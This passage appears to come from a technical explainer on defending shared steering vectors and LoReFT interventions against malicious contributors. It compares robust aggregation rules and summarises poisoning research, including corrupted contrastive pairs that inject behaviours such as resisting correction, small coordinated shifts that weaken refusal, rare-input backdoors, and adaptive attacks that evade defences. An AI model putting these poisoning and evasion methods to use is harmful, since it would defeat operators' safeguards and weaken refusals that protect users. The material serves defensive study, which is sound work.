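for the median, and the same without the last term for the trimmed mean. The first term is the attackers' effect. Recruiting more contributors doesn't reduce it if the bad share stays the same, but getting more examples from each one does, because the honest vectors then lie closer together and leave attackers less room. The middle term is ordinary sampling noise. The last term arises because a median differs from a mean when the data are lopsided. Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the first two terms.

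They tested the rules by training a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 simulated machines. Two of the machines had wrong labels, with each digit y replaced by 9 − y, so their updates looked plausible and contained no extreme values. Accuracy was 88.0% without the bad machines. With them, it fell to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

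These guarantees assume that all honest contributors draw their examples from the same distribution. The median also requires limited variance and skewness, and the trimmed mean requires extreme values to be rare. One version of the theory fits steering closely. In it, each party sends a finished answer once, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median. The proof covers quadratic problems, and computing an average is one, since the mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data. It requires

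$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(nKd)}{2K(1-\alpha)}} + \frac{\tilde C}{\sqrt n} < \frac12,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\tilde C$ depends on the data. Take vectors of 4,096 numbers, 20 pairs per contributor and one bad contributor in five. The first two terms alone exceed one half unless there are more than 110 contributors. The median may well work for a smaller group, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

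The number of dimensions also matters because small errors add up. If the median is off by the same small amount at each of 4,096 coordinates, the whole vector is off by √4096, or 64, times that amount. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the only assumption is that the honest data has bounded variance, the worst-case error of both coordinate-wise rules can grow with the square root of the dimension, while the best known methods avoid this growth. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the two rules for low-dimensional problems because they are simple and fast.

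Working on each coordinate separately can also remove something that every contributor agrees on. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all have a component of 0.58 along the direction of (1, 1, 1), but their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which has no component in that direction. The refusal direction normally combines many coordinates, so the median of the vectors needn't have the median amount of refusal. In the five-number example, the two match only if the refusal direction lies along a single coordinate.

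### The geometric median and Krum

The geometric median, FedReFT's rule, treats each vector as a whole and minimises the total distance:

$$g = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert x - v_i\rVert.$$

The geometric median minimises the total distance to the vectors, so every vector pulls on it equally hard, however far away it is. The plain mean minimises the total squared distance, so a vector twice as far away pulls twice as hard. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the answer for the five numbers is again 0.05. For the three vectors above, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which keeps the component they share.

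The geometric median has no general formula, so the operator has to approximate it in steps. Weiszfeld's algorithm, which Siddika and colleagues use to combine LoReFT interventions, starts from a guess and averages the vectors, weighting each by one divided by its distance from the guess. The result becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess barely changes. Each step takes only a little more computation than a plain mean. A minority of bad contributors can't move the result arbitrarily far, but they can move it further if the honest vectors are widely scattered.

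Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one contribution and discards the rest. The operator chooses the number of bad contributors to allow for, $f$, and gives each vector a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $N_i$ contains the K − f − 2 vectors closest to $v_i$. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score. With five contributions and f = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The neighbours of 0.05 are 0 and 0.1, so its score is 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005. The other ordinary values score between 0.0125 and 0.0325, and the outlier, 10, scores about 197. Krum therefore selects 0.05.

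Krum uses only the distances to near neighbours because two attackers could defeat a rule that used the distances to everyone. One could send a very distant vector to drag the mean away, and the other could submit a vector at that mean, which always has the smallest total squared distance. Another option is to examine every group of K − f vectors and choose the most compact one, but with 100 contributors, 20 of them bad, there are more than 10²⁰ groups, while Krum needs only 4,950 pairwise distances.

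The original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < K. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly different version that allows any $f$ below half of K. It bounds the squared distance between the output and the honest mean by

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{K-2f}\right)$$

times the honest vectors' average squared distance from their own mean. For five contributors and one attacker, $\kappa$ is 8, which puts the result within about 0.21 of the honest average in the example. This bound depends entirely on how closely the honest contributors agree.

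Blanchard and colleagues' original proof requires closer agreement. It assumes that honest vectors are drawn independently from one distribution and that their typical distance from its mean is small compared with the mean's length. For K = 5 and f = 1, that distance must be less than 24% of the mean's length, so two honest vectors would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more. In *AutoLexSteer*, even vectors with the same aim reached only 0.3 to 0.4.

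The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Result on the five numbers | Bad contributors it tolerates | What it assumes about honest contributions | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.01 | None | Everyone is honest | One pass |
| Clipping to length 1, then mean | 0.21 | No fixed limit, but each adds up to C/K | Lengths mostly below the limit | One pass |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.05 | Fewer than half | One distribution, limited variance and skewness | One sort per coordinate |
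| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.05 | Up to the trimmed share, which is below half | One distribution, few extreme values | One sort per coordinate |
| Geometric median | 0.05 | Fewer than half | Vectors close to a common centre | Several passes |
| Krum | 0.05 | Fewer than K/2 − 1 | One distribution, tightly clustered | Every pair of vectors |

Computing time is rarely a reason to avoid any of these rules for steering. Even Krum needs only about 20 million subtractions to compare 100 vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the operator combines the vectors once, not thousands of times as in federated training. For LoReFT interventions, the operator should apply the rules to the products $R^\top W$, $R^\top b$ and $R^\top R$, because two files can contain very different values of $R$, $W$ and $b$ but make the same edit.

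### Corrupted examples in real steering data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the examples used to compute a steering vector are corrupted (*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*). They used three open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B) and six behaviours: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive and resisting correction.

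For each behaviour, the team built the steering vector from 800 contrastive pairs and tested it on another 200. They corrupted up to 40% of the 800 and ran each experiment three times. They chose the steering strength using the clean vector and then kept it fixed. Their main measure was how much higher a raw score the model gave the answer that shows the behaviour than the one that doesn't.

Before changing any texts, the team moved the vector directly by adding artificial activations. Steering weakened as the vector turned further from its original direction, but the results varied a lot between runs. A vector can therefore point somewhat away from its original direction and still work.

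The main experiments used three kinds of corruption. Random corruption replaced pairs with strings of random characters, and mislabelling swapped the two texts in a pair. Coordinated corruption replaced pairs with pairs for another of the six behaviours, as an attacker might do to add a hidden effect. Steering mostly withstood all three when no more than 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Above that, the damage depended on the type of corruption. The last column of the table shows the results when the Lee–Valiant estimator, a robust alternative, replaced the mean.

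| Corruption | Effect on the vector | Effect on steering | With the Lee–Valiant estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Shorter, almost the same direction | Usually small | Matches the clean vector up to 30% corruption |
| Swapped labels | Much shorter, nearly the same direction | Clear loss above 20% for most behaviours | Close to the clean vector, except at 40% |
| Pairs for an opposed behaviour | Shorter and turned | Intended behaviour weakens, injected behaviour usually strengthens | Close to the clean vector |
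| Pairs for a similar behaviour | Turned slightly | Small and inconsistent changes, with a bias towards the injected behaviour | Inconsistent |

Let $v$ be the steering vector computed from clean pairs, and $p$ the share of pairs that are bad, either because they contain random text or because their two sides are swapped. Random text has about the same average activation on both sides of the subtraction, so it cancels and leaves $(1-p)v$. Each swapped pair subtracts what it should have added, which leaves $(1-2p)v$. At 30% corruption, the vector keeps 70% of its length with random text and 40% with swapped pairs, but its direction hardly changes. An operator can repair most of that damage by increasing the steering strength.

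Coordinated corruption gives $(1-p)v + pu$, where $u$ is the vector for the injected behaviour. On Llama, the vectors for coordinating with other AIs (the intended behaviour) and resisting correction (the injected one) had a cosine of −0.67. If both had length 1, replacing 30% of the pairs would reduce the component along the intended behaviour from 1 to 0.50 and raise the component along the injected behaviour from −0.67 to −0.17. Increasing the steering strength can't correct this, because the direction has changed. In the experiments on Llama, steering towards coordination weakened and the model became more inclined to resist correction. Coordination also weakened on Mistral and OLMo, but this injection didn't make those models more inclined to resist correction.

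The same calculation shows why injecting a similar behaviour does less visible damage. The vectors for coordination and power-seeking had a cosine of 0.80. At 30% corruption, the component along the intended behaviour would fall only from 1 to 0.94, and the component along the injected one would rise from 0.80 to 0.86. In several experiments of this kind, the corrupted vector steered better than the clean one. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a mixture of related examples may generalise better.

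An operator could easily miss corruption like this. The models' scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge barely changed, and the vector often still produced enough of the intended behaviour to seem fine. When a language model judged open-ended answers, its scores showed the same pattern as the main results but were noisier.

The 10 to 20% range is not a safe limit for refusal. Anderson and colleagues didn't measure answers to harmful requests, and their attacker used ready-made examples instead of designing them to do as much harm as possible. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack also falls outside the range because it made small changes to all 40 texts. Robust averaging works by comparing a minority of unusual examples with the rest, and this attack left no clean majority for the comparison.

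### How the Lee–Valiant estimator works

In *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, Lee and Valiant (2022) proposed a three-step method for estimating a mean. For steering, its estimates replace the two averages used to compute a steering vector.

1. Estimate a rough centre $c$ from part of the data by the median of means. This splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of those averages.
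2. Measure every activation's distance from $c$ and drop the $t$ farthest.
3. Return

$$\hat\mu = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(x_i - c),$$

where $n$ is the total number of activations and $S$ contains those that were neither dropped nor used to find $c$.

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, adapted the method for practical use. They used half the data, split into ten groups, to estimate the rough centre, and set $t$ to the expected number of bad examples. They also tried a simpler version that just averages the activations in $S$, which did slightly better. Five numbers are too few to split, but the operator can use their median, 0.05, as the rough centre, then drop the 10 and average the other four. The result is 0.0125, exactly the honest average, which none of the rules in the earlier table recovered.

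Lee and Valiant's theorem covers independent samples from one distribution that sometimes produces extreme values, not samples chosen by an attacker, so it doesn't explain this success on corrupted data. Even at its most lenient settings, it requires tens of billions of samples. Lee and Valiant did not try to reduce the constants, and the practical versions ignore them. The case for using the estimator on steering data therefore rests on experiments.

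The estimator works well when bad examples lie far from the good ones, but it can make the estimate worse when they don't. Suppose seven good examples have the values 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 along some direction, with a mean of 8, and the operator expects three bad ones. If the bad examples are all at −20, the median of the ten values is 5. The three values farthest from the median are the bad ones, and dropping them brings the mean back to 8.

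Now suppose the three bad examples are all at 5, in the middle of the good ones. The median is 5.5, and the three values farthest from it are 10, 12 and 14, all of them good. Dropping them gives a mean of 5, the value the attacker submitted. The plain mean would have been 7.1, much closer to the truth.

Anderson and colleagues found a similar failure on Llama when they corrupted the wealth-seeking examples with power-seeking ones. The vectors for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.77. The estimator treated good examples as outliers, and its vector ended up closer to the power-seeking vector than the plain average was. When the intended and injected behaviours were similar, the estimator still usually reduced the injected one, but it sometimes weakened the intended one too.

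### Why the other robust estimators barely helped

Anderson and colleagues also tried median of means, coordinate-wise pruning and a more elaborate method called quantum entropy scoring. Most of these gave results almost identical to the plain average of the corrupted data. The team suggests this is because activations don't follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and there are usually fewer examples than dimensions.

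Both reasons concern how modern estimators find bad data. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud where each coordinate varies by about 1, almost every point is about $\sqrt d$ from the centre. An attacker can put a tight cluster of bad points at the same distance. No single bad point looks unusual, but if they make up a share $\eta$ of the data, together they move the mean by about $\eta\sqrt d$. With 4,096 dimensions and 10% bad points, the mean moves by about 6.4, whereas sampling noise with 800 good points would move it by only about 2.3.

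The cluster does leave a trace, because the data vary unusually much along the line from the centre to the cluster. Quantum entropy scoring and related filters look for directions with too much variation and remove the points responsible. To do so, they need to know how much variation is normal. With many more examples than dimensions, the largest variance of clean data in any direction is close to 1. With few examples, chance makes it much larger, at roughly

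$$\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers in each activation, so this value is almost 9 with 800 examples. A filter with a threshold near 1 would keep removing good data, while a threshold near 9 could let a subtle cluster through.

Anderson and Phillips tested quantum entropy scoring on 500 artificial data points in 500 dimensions, with a tenth of the points bad, and found that its threshold mattered a lot. The plain mean had an error of 2.47. Quantum entropy scoring had an error of 20.81 with its original threshold and 1.04 with one adjusted for the small sample, about as good as averaging only the clean points. On steering data, the method often found no outliers. Real activations probably vary much more in some directions than in others even without tampering, so unusual variation is weaker evidence of tampering than it is in Gaussian data.

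Median of means may have failed for a simpler reason. If the operator splits 800 examples at random into ten groups and a fifth of them are bad, each group has about 16 bad examples. All ten averages then shift by a similar amount, and so does their median. So it is puzzling that the method did nearly as well as the best ones in several of Anderson and Phillips's artificial tests, a result they also call surprising. In the same tests, Lee–Valiant often did little better than the plain mean, although it was the best method on steering data. An operator who relied on the artificial tests alone could easily have chosen the wrong rule for steering data.

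Taking a robust average of the differences within each pair didn't help either. It usually removed less of the corruption than handling the two sets of activations separately.

Anderson and colleagues repeated some experiments with 8,068 training examples per behaviour to see whether more data would solve the problem. The results varied less between runs, but corruption still had a clear effect and Lee–Valiant still removed only part of it. The team concludes that small datasets aren't the only reason robust estimators fall short. This is good evidence, since the examples now outnumbered Llama's 3,072 dimensions, but it isn't conclusive. The theory behind the filters requires a number of examples proportional to $d/\eta^2$, which is about 77,000 before any constant factors when a fifth of the data is bad.

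### Counting examples or counting contributors

All the percentages in Anderson and colleagues' experiments are shares of examples, but an operator of a shared model needs to know how many malicious people the system can tolerate. That number depends on how many examples each person supplies. If 20 people each supply 40 of the 800 pairs, 20% corruption corresponds to four malicious people. But if nine people supply 40 pairs each and a tenth person supplies 440, that one person controls 55% of the data. If that person is malicious, a rule that protects the majority of examples would protect the malicious ones.

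The operator can prevent this by computing a separate vector from each person's pairs and then applying a robust rule to the vectors, so that each contributor counts once. Yin and colleagues' one-round method works this way. In the second case, the person with 440 pairs would supply only one vector in ten.

Grouping examples by contributor also fixes the weakness of median of means. If 20 people supply 40 pairs each and four of them are malicious, random groups of 40 would contain about eight bad pairs each. Almost no group would be clean. If each group is one person's pairs, 16 of the 20 averages are clean, so the median is taken over a set with an honest majority.

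This protection makes each vector noisier, because the vector now depends on only a few dozen pairs. It also gives someone who carefully prepared 400 good pairs no more influence than someone who submitted five. Capping how many pairs each person can submit is a compromise. The method also needs a reliable record of who submitted what, and it fails if one party can pose as many contributors (a Sybil attack).

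Careless mistakes are better handled within each person's examples than by comparing contributors. If each of 20 people accidentally swaps the labels on a tenth of their pairs, all 20 vectors become about 20% shorter. No vector stands out, so a median across contributors keeps the error. A robust average within each person's examples could remove some of it. An operator could therefore use one robust rule within each contribution to catch mistakes and another across contributions to limit the influence of malicious contributors, although discarding data twice would lose more good examples.

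No published experiment appears to have tested any of these rules on steering vectors from many independent contributors, some of them malicious. FedReFT's clients were all honest. Trying the rules would not take much work, because González and colleagues built *ByzFL* so that its rules and simulated attacks also run on plain arrays of numbers, outside federated training. In the simplest form of the problem they describe, each party sends one vector and the server combines them once. Combining contributions into a shared steering vector has the same form. However, that form also assumes that all honest parties draw their data from the same distribution, and steering contributors with different aims would not.

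## Where robust averaging fails

Robust averaging relies on honest contributions resembling one another and bad ones standing out. It can fail when honest contributors disagree, when vectors have thousands of coordinates, when the harm appears only on rare inputs, or when attackers adapt to the defence. Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter in practice, and the optimistic view depends on assumptions that open steering projects may not meet.

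### When honest contributors disagree

Suppose 100 people each contribute a steering vector. Ninety of the vectors have no component along the anti-refusal direction, and the other ten have a component of 1. The ten contributors might be honest people, such as nurses and crime novelists, who are tired of a model that refuses harmless questions and have built something like the compliance vector that Xiong and colleagues tested. The average of the honest contributions along this direction is 0.1 if those ten are honest, but 0 if they are attackers.

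The operator receives the same 100 vectors whether the ten are honest or attackers, so any rule gives the same answer in both cases. An answer of 0 is off by 0.1 if the ten are honest, and an answer of 0.1 is off by 0.1 if they are attackers. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.05, which is off by 0.05 in both cases.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a general lower bound. Let $\delta$ be the share of bad contributors, and let $\zeta^2$ be a limit on the honest contributors' average squared distance from their own mean. For a single average, their construction gives

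$$\text{worst-case error} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\zeta\sqrt{\delta}.$$

If all 100 people in the example are honest, their average squared distance from the mean is 0.09. This is within a limit of $\zeta^2 = 0.1$, and with $\delta = 0.1$ the formula gives 0.05. The full theorem also covers training, where the error remains however many rounds are run. Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that good rules come within a constant factor of the bound, leaving little room for improvement.

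The bound grows with $\zeta$, so it matters more when contributors want different behaviours. Suppose 90 people submit the same vector of length one, and ten others submit a different vector at right angles to it. By the same argument, any rule may be off by at least 0.07, or 7% of the length of the 90 people's average. Now suppose the 90 want 90 different behaviours, with vectors at right angles to one another. Their average has a length of only 0.105, and ten matching submissions create an unavoidable error of 0.05, almost half that length. Increasing the steering strength to compensate for the short average would also increase the error.

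Most robust rules handle the ambiguity by favouring the majority, which can erase what an honest minority wants. Suppose 60 of 100 contributors supply vectors for Spanish, and the other 40 supply vectors for Spanish with extra caution about harmful requests. Suppose also that the refusal direction lies along one coordinate, where the 40 vectors have a value of 1 and the 60 have 0. The mean there is 0.4, but the median is 0. An operator who chose the median to protect refusal would have removed the extra caution that 40 people supplied.

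Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect by training a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 honest simulated machines. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the machines held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the coordinate-wise median reached only 80.4% because its classifier had learned just the two or three most common digits. In a second experiment, five of 25 machines were malicious and copied one honest machine's updates. No filter can distinguish a copy from the original, and the copies made that machine's digits look far more typical than they were.

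The table shows accuracy in both experiments and the effect of adding a step called bucketing, which randomly pairs the contributions and averages each pair before applying the rule.

| Rule | All honest | All honest, with bucketing | Five copying machines | Five copying machines, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
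| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing averages contributions in pairs, which helps because the averages differ from one another less than the original contributions do. But one bad contribution spoils its pair, so 20% bad contributors can spoil up to 40% of the pairs. Centred clipping, the best robust rule in both experiments, starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each contribution can move the result from that guess. The operator has to choose both the guess and the limit.

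Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way around the lower bound: a large enough model can often fit every participant's data at once, so honest updates shrink towards zero as training succeeds, and attackers become easier to spot. This argument is convincing for digit classifiers, but it doesn't carry over well to steering. No fixed vector can satisfy both a person who wants bullet points and one who wants plain paragraphs. And if the operator averages the contributions only once, there is no training during which they could converge.

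An operator can avoid much of the problem by averaging only vectors meant to produce the same behaviour. That lowers $\zeta$, but not to zero, since even vectors for the same word differed considerably in *AutoLexSteer*.

### Small shifts across thousands of coordinates

Suppose honest contributors all want the same thing, and their vectors vary around a common mean with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. If the coordinates vary independently, a typical honest vector lies √4096, or 64, from the mean. Attackers who shift the combined vector by 0.1 in every coordinate move it a distance of 0.1 × 64 = 6.4, although no single coordinate looks wrong.

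Ordinary sampling error also typically puts the mean of 100 honest vectors about 6.4 from the true mean. But this error is spread randomly over every direction, so only about 0.1 of that 6.4 falls along the refusal direction. Attackers can choose the signs of their small shifts so that most of the 6.4 falls along it, provided the refusal direction involves many coordinates.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that if a share $\varepsilon$ of $d$-dimensional data is bad, both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can be off by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, even with unlimited data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states the result for the geometric median formally. The Tukey median, which uses projections of the data onto every direction,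 avoids the dependence on dimension, but computing it exactly is impractical in high dimensions.

The best reply is the idea behind quantum entropy scoring, which is to search for the direction in which the bad contributions line up. To move the mean by $m$, a share $\varepsilon$ of the contributions has to lie about $m/\varepsilon$ away from it on average, which adds roughly

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{m}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{m^2}{\varepsilon}$$

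to the variance in that direction. If 10% of contributors move the mean by 6.4, they add about 410 to a variance that is normally 1. With only 100 contributions, chance alone can produce a variance of about 55 in some direction, but 410 would still stand out.

A smaller shift is harder to find. Moving the mean by 0.5 along the refusal direction adds only 2.5 to the variance, which a general search would not distinguish from chance variation. An operator who already knew to check that direction would be much more likely to notice the shift, because 0.5 is five times the normal sampling error along it.

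More contributors would make the search more sensitive, but the theoretical guarantees require far more than any existing steering project has. With 4,096 dimensions and 10% bad contributors, Diakonikolas and Kane's strongest guarantee for this kind of data requires about 410,000 samples before constant factors, and a weaker one requires about 41,000.

### What small shifts did in experiments

Robust rules can do worse than no defence against small, coordinated shifts. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, trained an image classifier on 51 simulated machines, about 20% of them malicious. Each malicious machine changed its values by one standard deviation, well within the range of honest values. The classifier lost 28% of its original accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under a version of the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan (which combines Krum with trimming), and 66%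 under Krum.

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the malicious values with everyone else's. Krum can select a malicious vector and discard the rest. Trimming throws away honest values at the extremes and can keep malicious ones nearer the middle.

The same study planted backdoors meant to make the classifier give a chosen answer whenever an image contained a certain pattern. The pattern worked on 7% of images under plain averaging and on 81 to 95% under the robust rules. Plain averaging still isn't preferable, because a single contributor can move a plain mean anywhere. With stronger settings on a simpler task, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging too.

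These results probably overstate the danger when an operator averages contributed steering vectors only once. Baruch and colleagues' attackers shifted the average slightly in every round of a long training run, so the shifts could accumulate, whereas a single average can be shifted only once. But small shifts could also accumulate if an operator recomputes the average regularly, starting each time from the last result.

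Newer rules limit the damage better in high dimensions, but their protection depends on how operators implement them. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) examined strong rules that are too slow to run on a whole neural network, so practical versions split the coordinates into chunks and process each one separately. An attack called HiDRA biased every chunk, and the total bias came close to the theoretical maximum. Steering vectors largely avoid this problem because a vector of 4,096 numbers is small enough to process without splitting.

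Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, removed the need for chunks even in large models. Their method, RandEigen, repeatedly finds the direction with the most variation and filters out contributions that lie far along it. It limits the error to

$$\lVert \text{output} - \text{honest mean}\rVert \le \beta\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert}$ is the honest contributions' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most. For the medians and the trimmed mean, $\beta$ can grow with $\sqrt{d}$. For RandEigen it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, apart from logarithmic factors.

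Unlike earlier filters, RandEigen also needs no advance estimate of how much honest contributions vary. In tests it neutralised ten attacks, including HiDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points when nobody attacked. The proof requires fewer than one in twelve contributors to be malicious, although the method still worked in tests when 20% were.

The bound still depends on how closely the honest contributors agree. If 50 honest people submit a Spanish vector of length one and 50 submit a bullet-point vector of the same length at right angles to it, the standard deviation in the widest direction is 0.71. The honest average also has a length of 0.71, so even with $\beta = 1$ the bound would allow an error as large as the average. Lee and colleagues also say they don't address attacks that succeed while barely moving the average, which can include backdoors.

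### Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

A robust rule compares the numbers in contributions, not the behaviour they produce. A contribution can match the others on ordinary inputs and still cause harm on inputs that almost nobody tests.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied backdoors of this kind in federated learning. They trained image classifiers to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a text predictor to finish sentences about Athens negatively. Each backdoor targeted inputs that the model would normally handle correctly. These inputs were rare or missing in the training data, so honest participants had few examples that could correct the error.

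Their main theorem connects backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Put the activations that one layer produces for a set of ordinary and rare inputs into a matrix. If none of these activations is a combination of the others, there is a change to the layer's weights that leaves its output unchanged on every ordinary input but produces the attacker's chosen output on every rare one. The smallest such change, $\Delta$, satisfies

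$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of rare inputs, $\epsilon$ is the size of the input changes that would fool the model, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix, which is close to zero when some activations are nearly combinations of others. A model that is easy to fool with small changes to its inputs can therefore be easy to backdoor with small changes to its weights, and limiting the size of updates may not keep the backdoor out.

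Wang and colleagues also proved that checking whether a network contains any backdoor is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They constructed networks whose backdoors occupy so little of the input space that gradient-based methods would almost certainly miss them. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that every real backdoor is hard to find.

In the experiments, the backdoors worked when attackers made up as little as 0.5 to 1% of participants. When the attackers controlled the updates they sent and kept them within the size limits, the backdoors got past every defence in the main comparison, including clipping, Krum and the geometric median. Krum sometimes made the backdoor stronger by selecting the attacker's update and discarding honest ones.

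Krum blocked a weaker attack in which participants could change only their training data, but it also never selected updates from honest participants who had correctly labelled photos of Southwest planes. Those photos were the best available correction for the backdoor, because the attack weakened as more honest participants held them. Krum rejected these honest updates because their data was unusual, as happened with the rare digits in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment.

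A LoReFT intervention suits such a backdoor better than a fixed steering vector does. If the operator's test activations vary in all 4,096 dimensions, any LoReFT intervention that has an effect must change at least one of those activations. But the change may be too small to notice on ordinary text and large on a rare phrase. A gated edit, by contrast, can leave every test activation unchanged.

Averaging such an intervention with 99 harmless ones divides its effect by 100, but LoReFT doesn't limit the size of $W$, so an attacker could try to compensate with a larger edit on the rare inputs. An operator could respond by applying the robust rule to the interventions' edits instead of their parameters. For each activation, the model would compute all 100 edits and take their median. When the rare phrase appeared, the malicious edit would differ from the rest and have little effect on the median.

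The advantage of comparing contributions at each token is that the comparison happens when the backdoor acts. This would require extra computation for every token, and it would work only if most contributors were honest and wanted similar edits. No published experiment appears to have tried it on steering interventions.

### When attackers respond to the defence

Researchers often test a defence against attacks that predate it, but real attackers can learn from earlier attempts. In *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) tested attackers who could see each new version of a shared model but not the server's rule for combining updates or anyone else's updates. Adapting to what they saw increased the success of their backdoors by an average of 47% against nine robust rules, on two datasets.

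McGaughey and colleagues attribute the result partly to disagreement among honest participants. A rule that tolerates normal variation has to accept larger differences in the directions where honest participants vary most, and an attacker can change the model's behaviour while staying within those limits. On this account, a steering project that welcomes very different contributions also gives attackers more room to do this.

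Attackers also don't need to coordinate closely. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studied compromised devices that shared a goal but never communicated. The devices got past eight defences across six datasets without knowing which defence the server used. Their goal was to reduce the classifier's accuracy, not to plant hidden behaviour, so the study provides little evidence about how easily uncoordinated contributors could weaken a model's refusals.

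Defenders have responded by giving the server a trusted reference. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to build trust. Its defence uses at least two participants known to be honest as references, and tries to keep unusual honest updates that other filters would discard. The paper reports better results than existing methods on three datasets, with both low and high shares of attackers.

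EnCAgg relies on malicious updates resembling one another more than honest updates do, and differing from honest updates more than honest updates differ from one another. McGaughey and colleagues designed their attack so that this pattern wouldn't hold. Neither paper appears to test its method against the other's, so it isn't clear whether EnCAgg would stop the attack.

Another option is a small set of examples that the operator has checked. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use such a set to compute a trusted reference direction and pull every update towards it, which lets them relax the usual limit on the share of attackers. Mouri and colleagues agree that trusted data can help, but object that federated learning isn't supposed to leave any client data on the server. This objection hardly applies to steering,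 because an operator can write contrastive pairs without touching anyone's private data.

A trusted reference is less useful when contributors want different things. In the basic version of Xiao and colleagues' method, each participant replaces its own update $g$ with

$$v = (1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\,r, \qquad \lambda = c\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, r)\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the reference, which the server supplies, and $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The participant then sends $v$ to the server, which averages the results. Suppose the reference is a Spanish vector, $c$ is 1, and someone's own update is a bullet-point vector at right angles to it. Then $\lambda$ is 1, and the formula turns the contribution into a Spanish vector of the same length. A smaller $c$ would preserve more of the bullet points, but also more of an attack. The operator would really need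 a separate reference for each behaviour, and at that point might need fewer contributors.

Attackers can also learn more when the operator releases new combined vectors more often. They can learn a good deal if the operator publishes a new average after every submission, but if the operator combines contributions once and closes submissions, they can't use the result to improve their next attempt. Releasing updates in occasional large batches would reduce this feedback without changing the averaging rule.

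### The case that real deployments are safer

Some researchers think that papers on poisoning exaggerate the danger. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that well-known attacks assume control of up to 25% of participants. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to reach 25%. The paper's own experiments used much smaller shares, with stronger attacks than earlier work had tried.

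The table shows accuracy on three datasets under plain averaging, with no robust rule. In the middle column, attackers could change only their training data. In the last column, there were a tenth as many attackers, but they could send any update.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of participants poison their data | 0.01% send malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
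| CIFAR10 (photos) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Poisoned data reduced accuracy only slightly. Malicious updates reduced it more, by 10 points on FEMNIST when one participant in 10,000 was malicious, but the models still worked. With robust averaging rules, even 1% of participants being malicious reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Simple clipping protected the model about as well as more sophisticated rules, and limiting how much data each participant could contribute was highly effective against poisoned data.

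Complicated rules can also do more harm than the attacks they prevent. With no attackers and uneven data, Krum reduced accuracy on the photos from 86.6% to 46.9%, while clipping left it unchanged. An operator who expects few attackers therefore has good reason to start with clipping.

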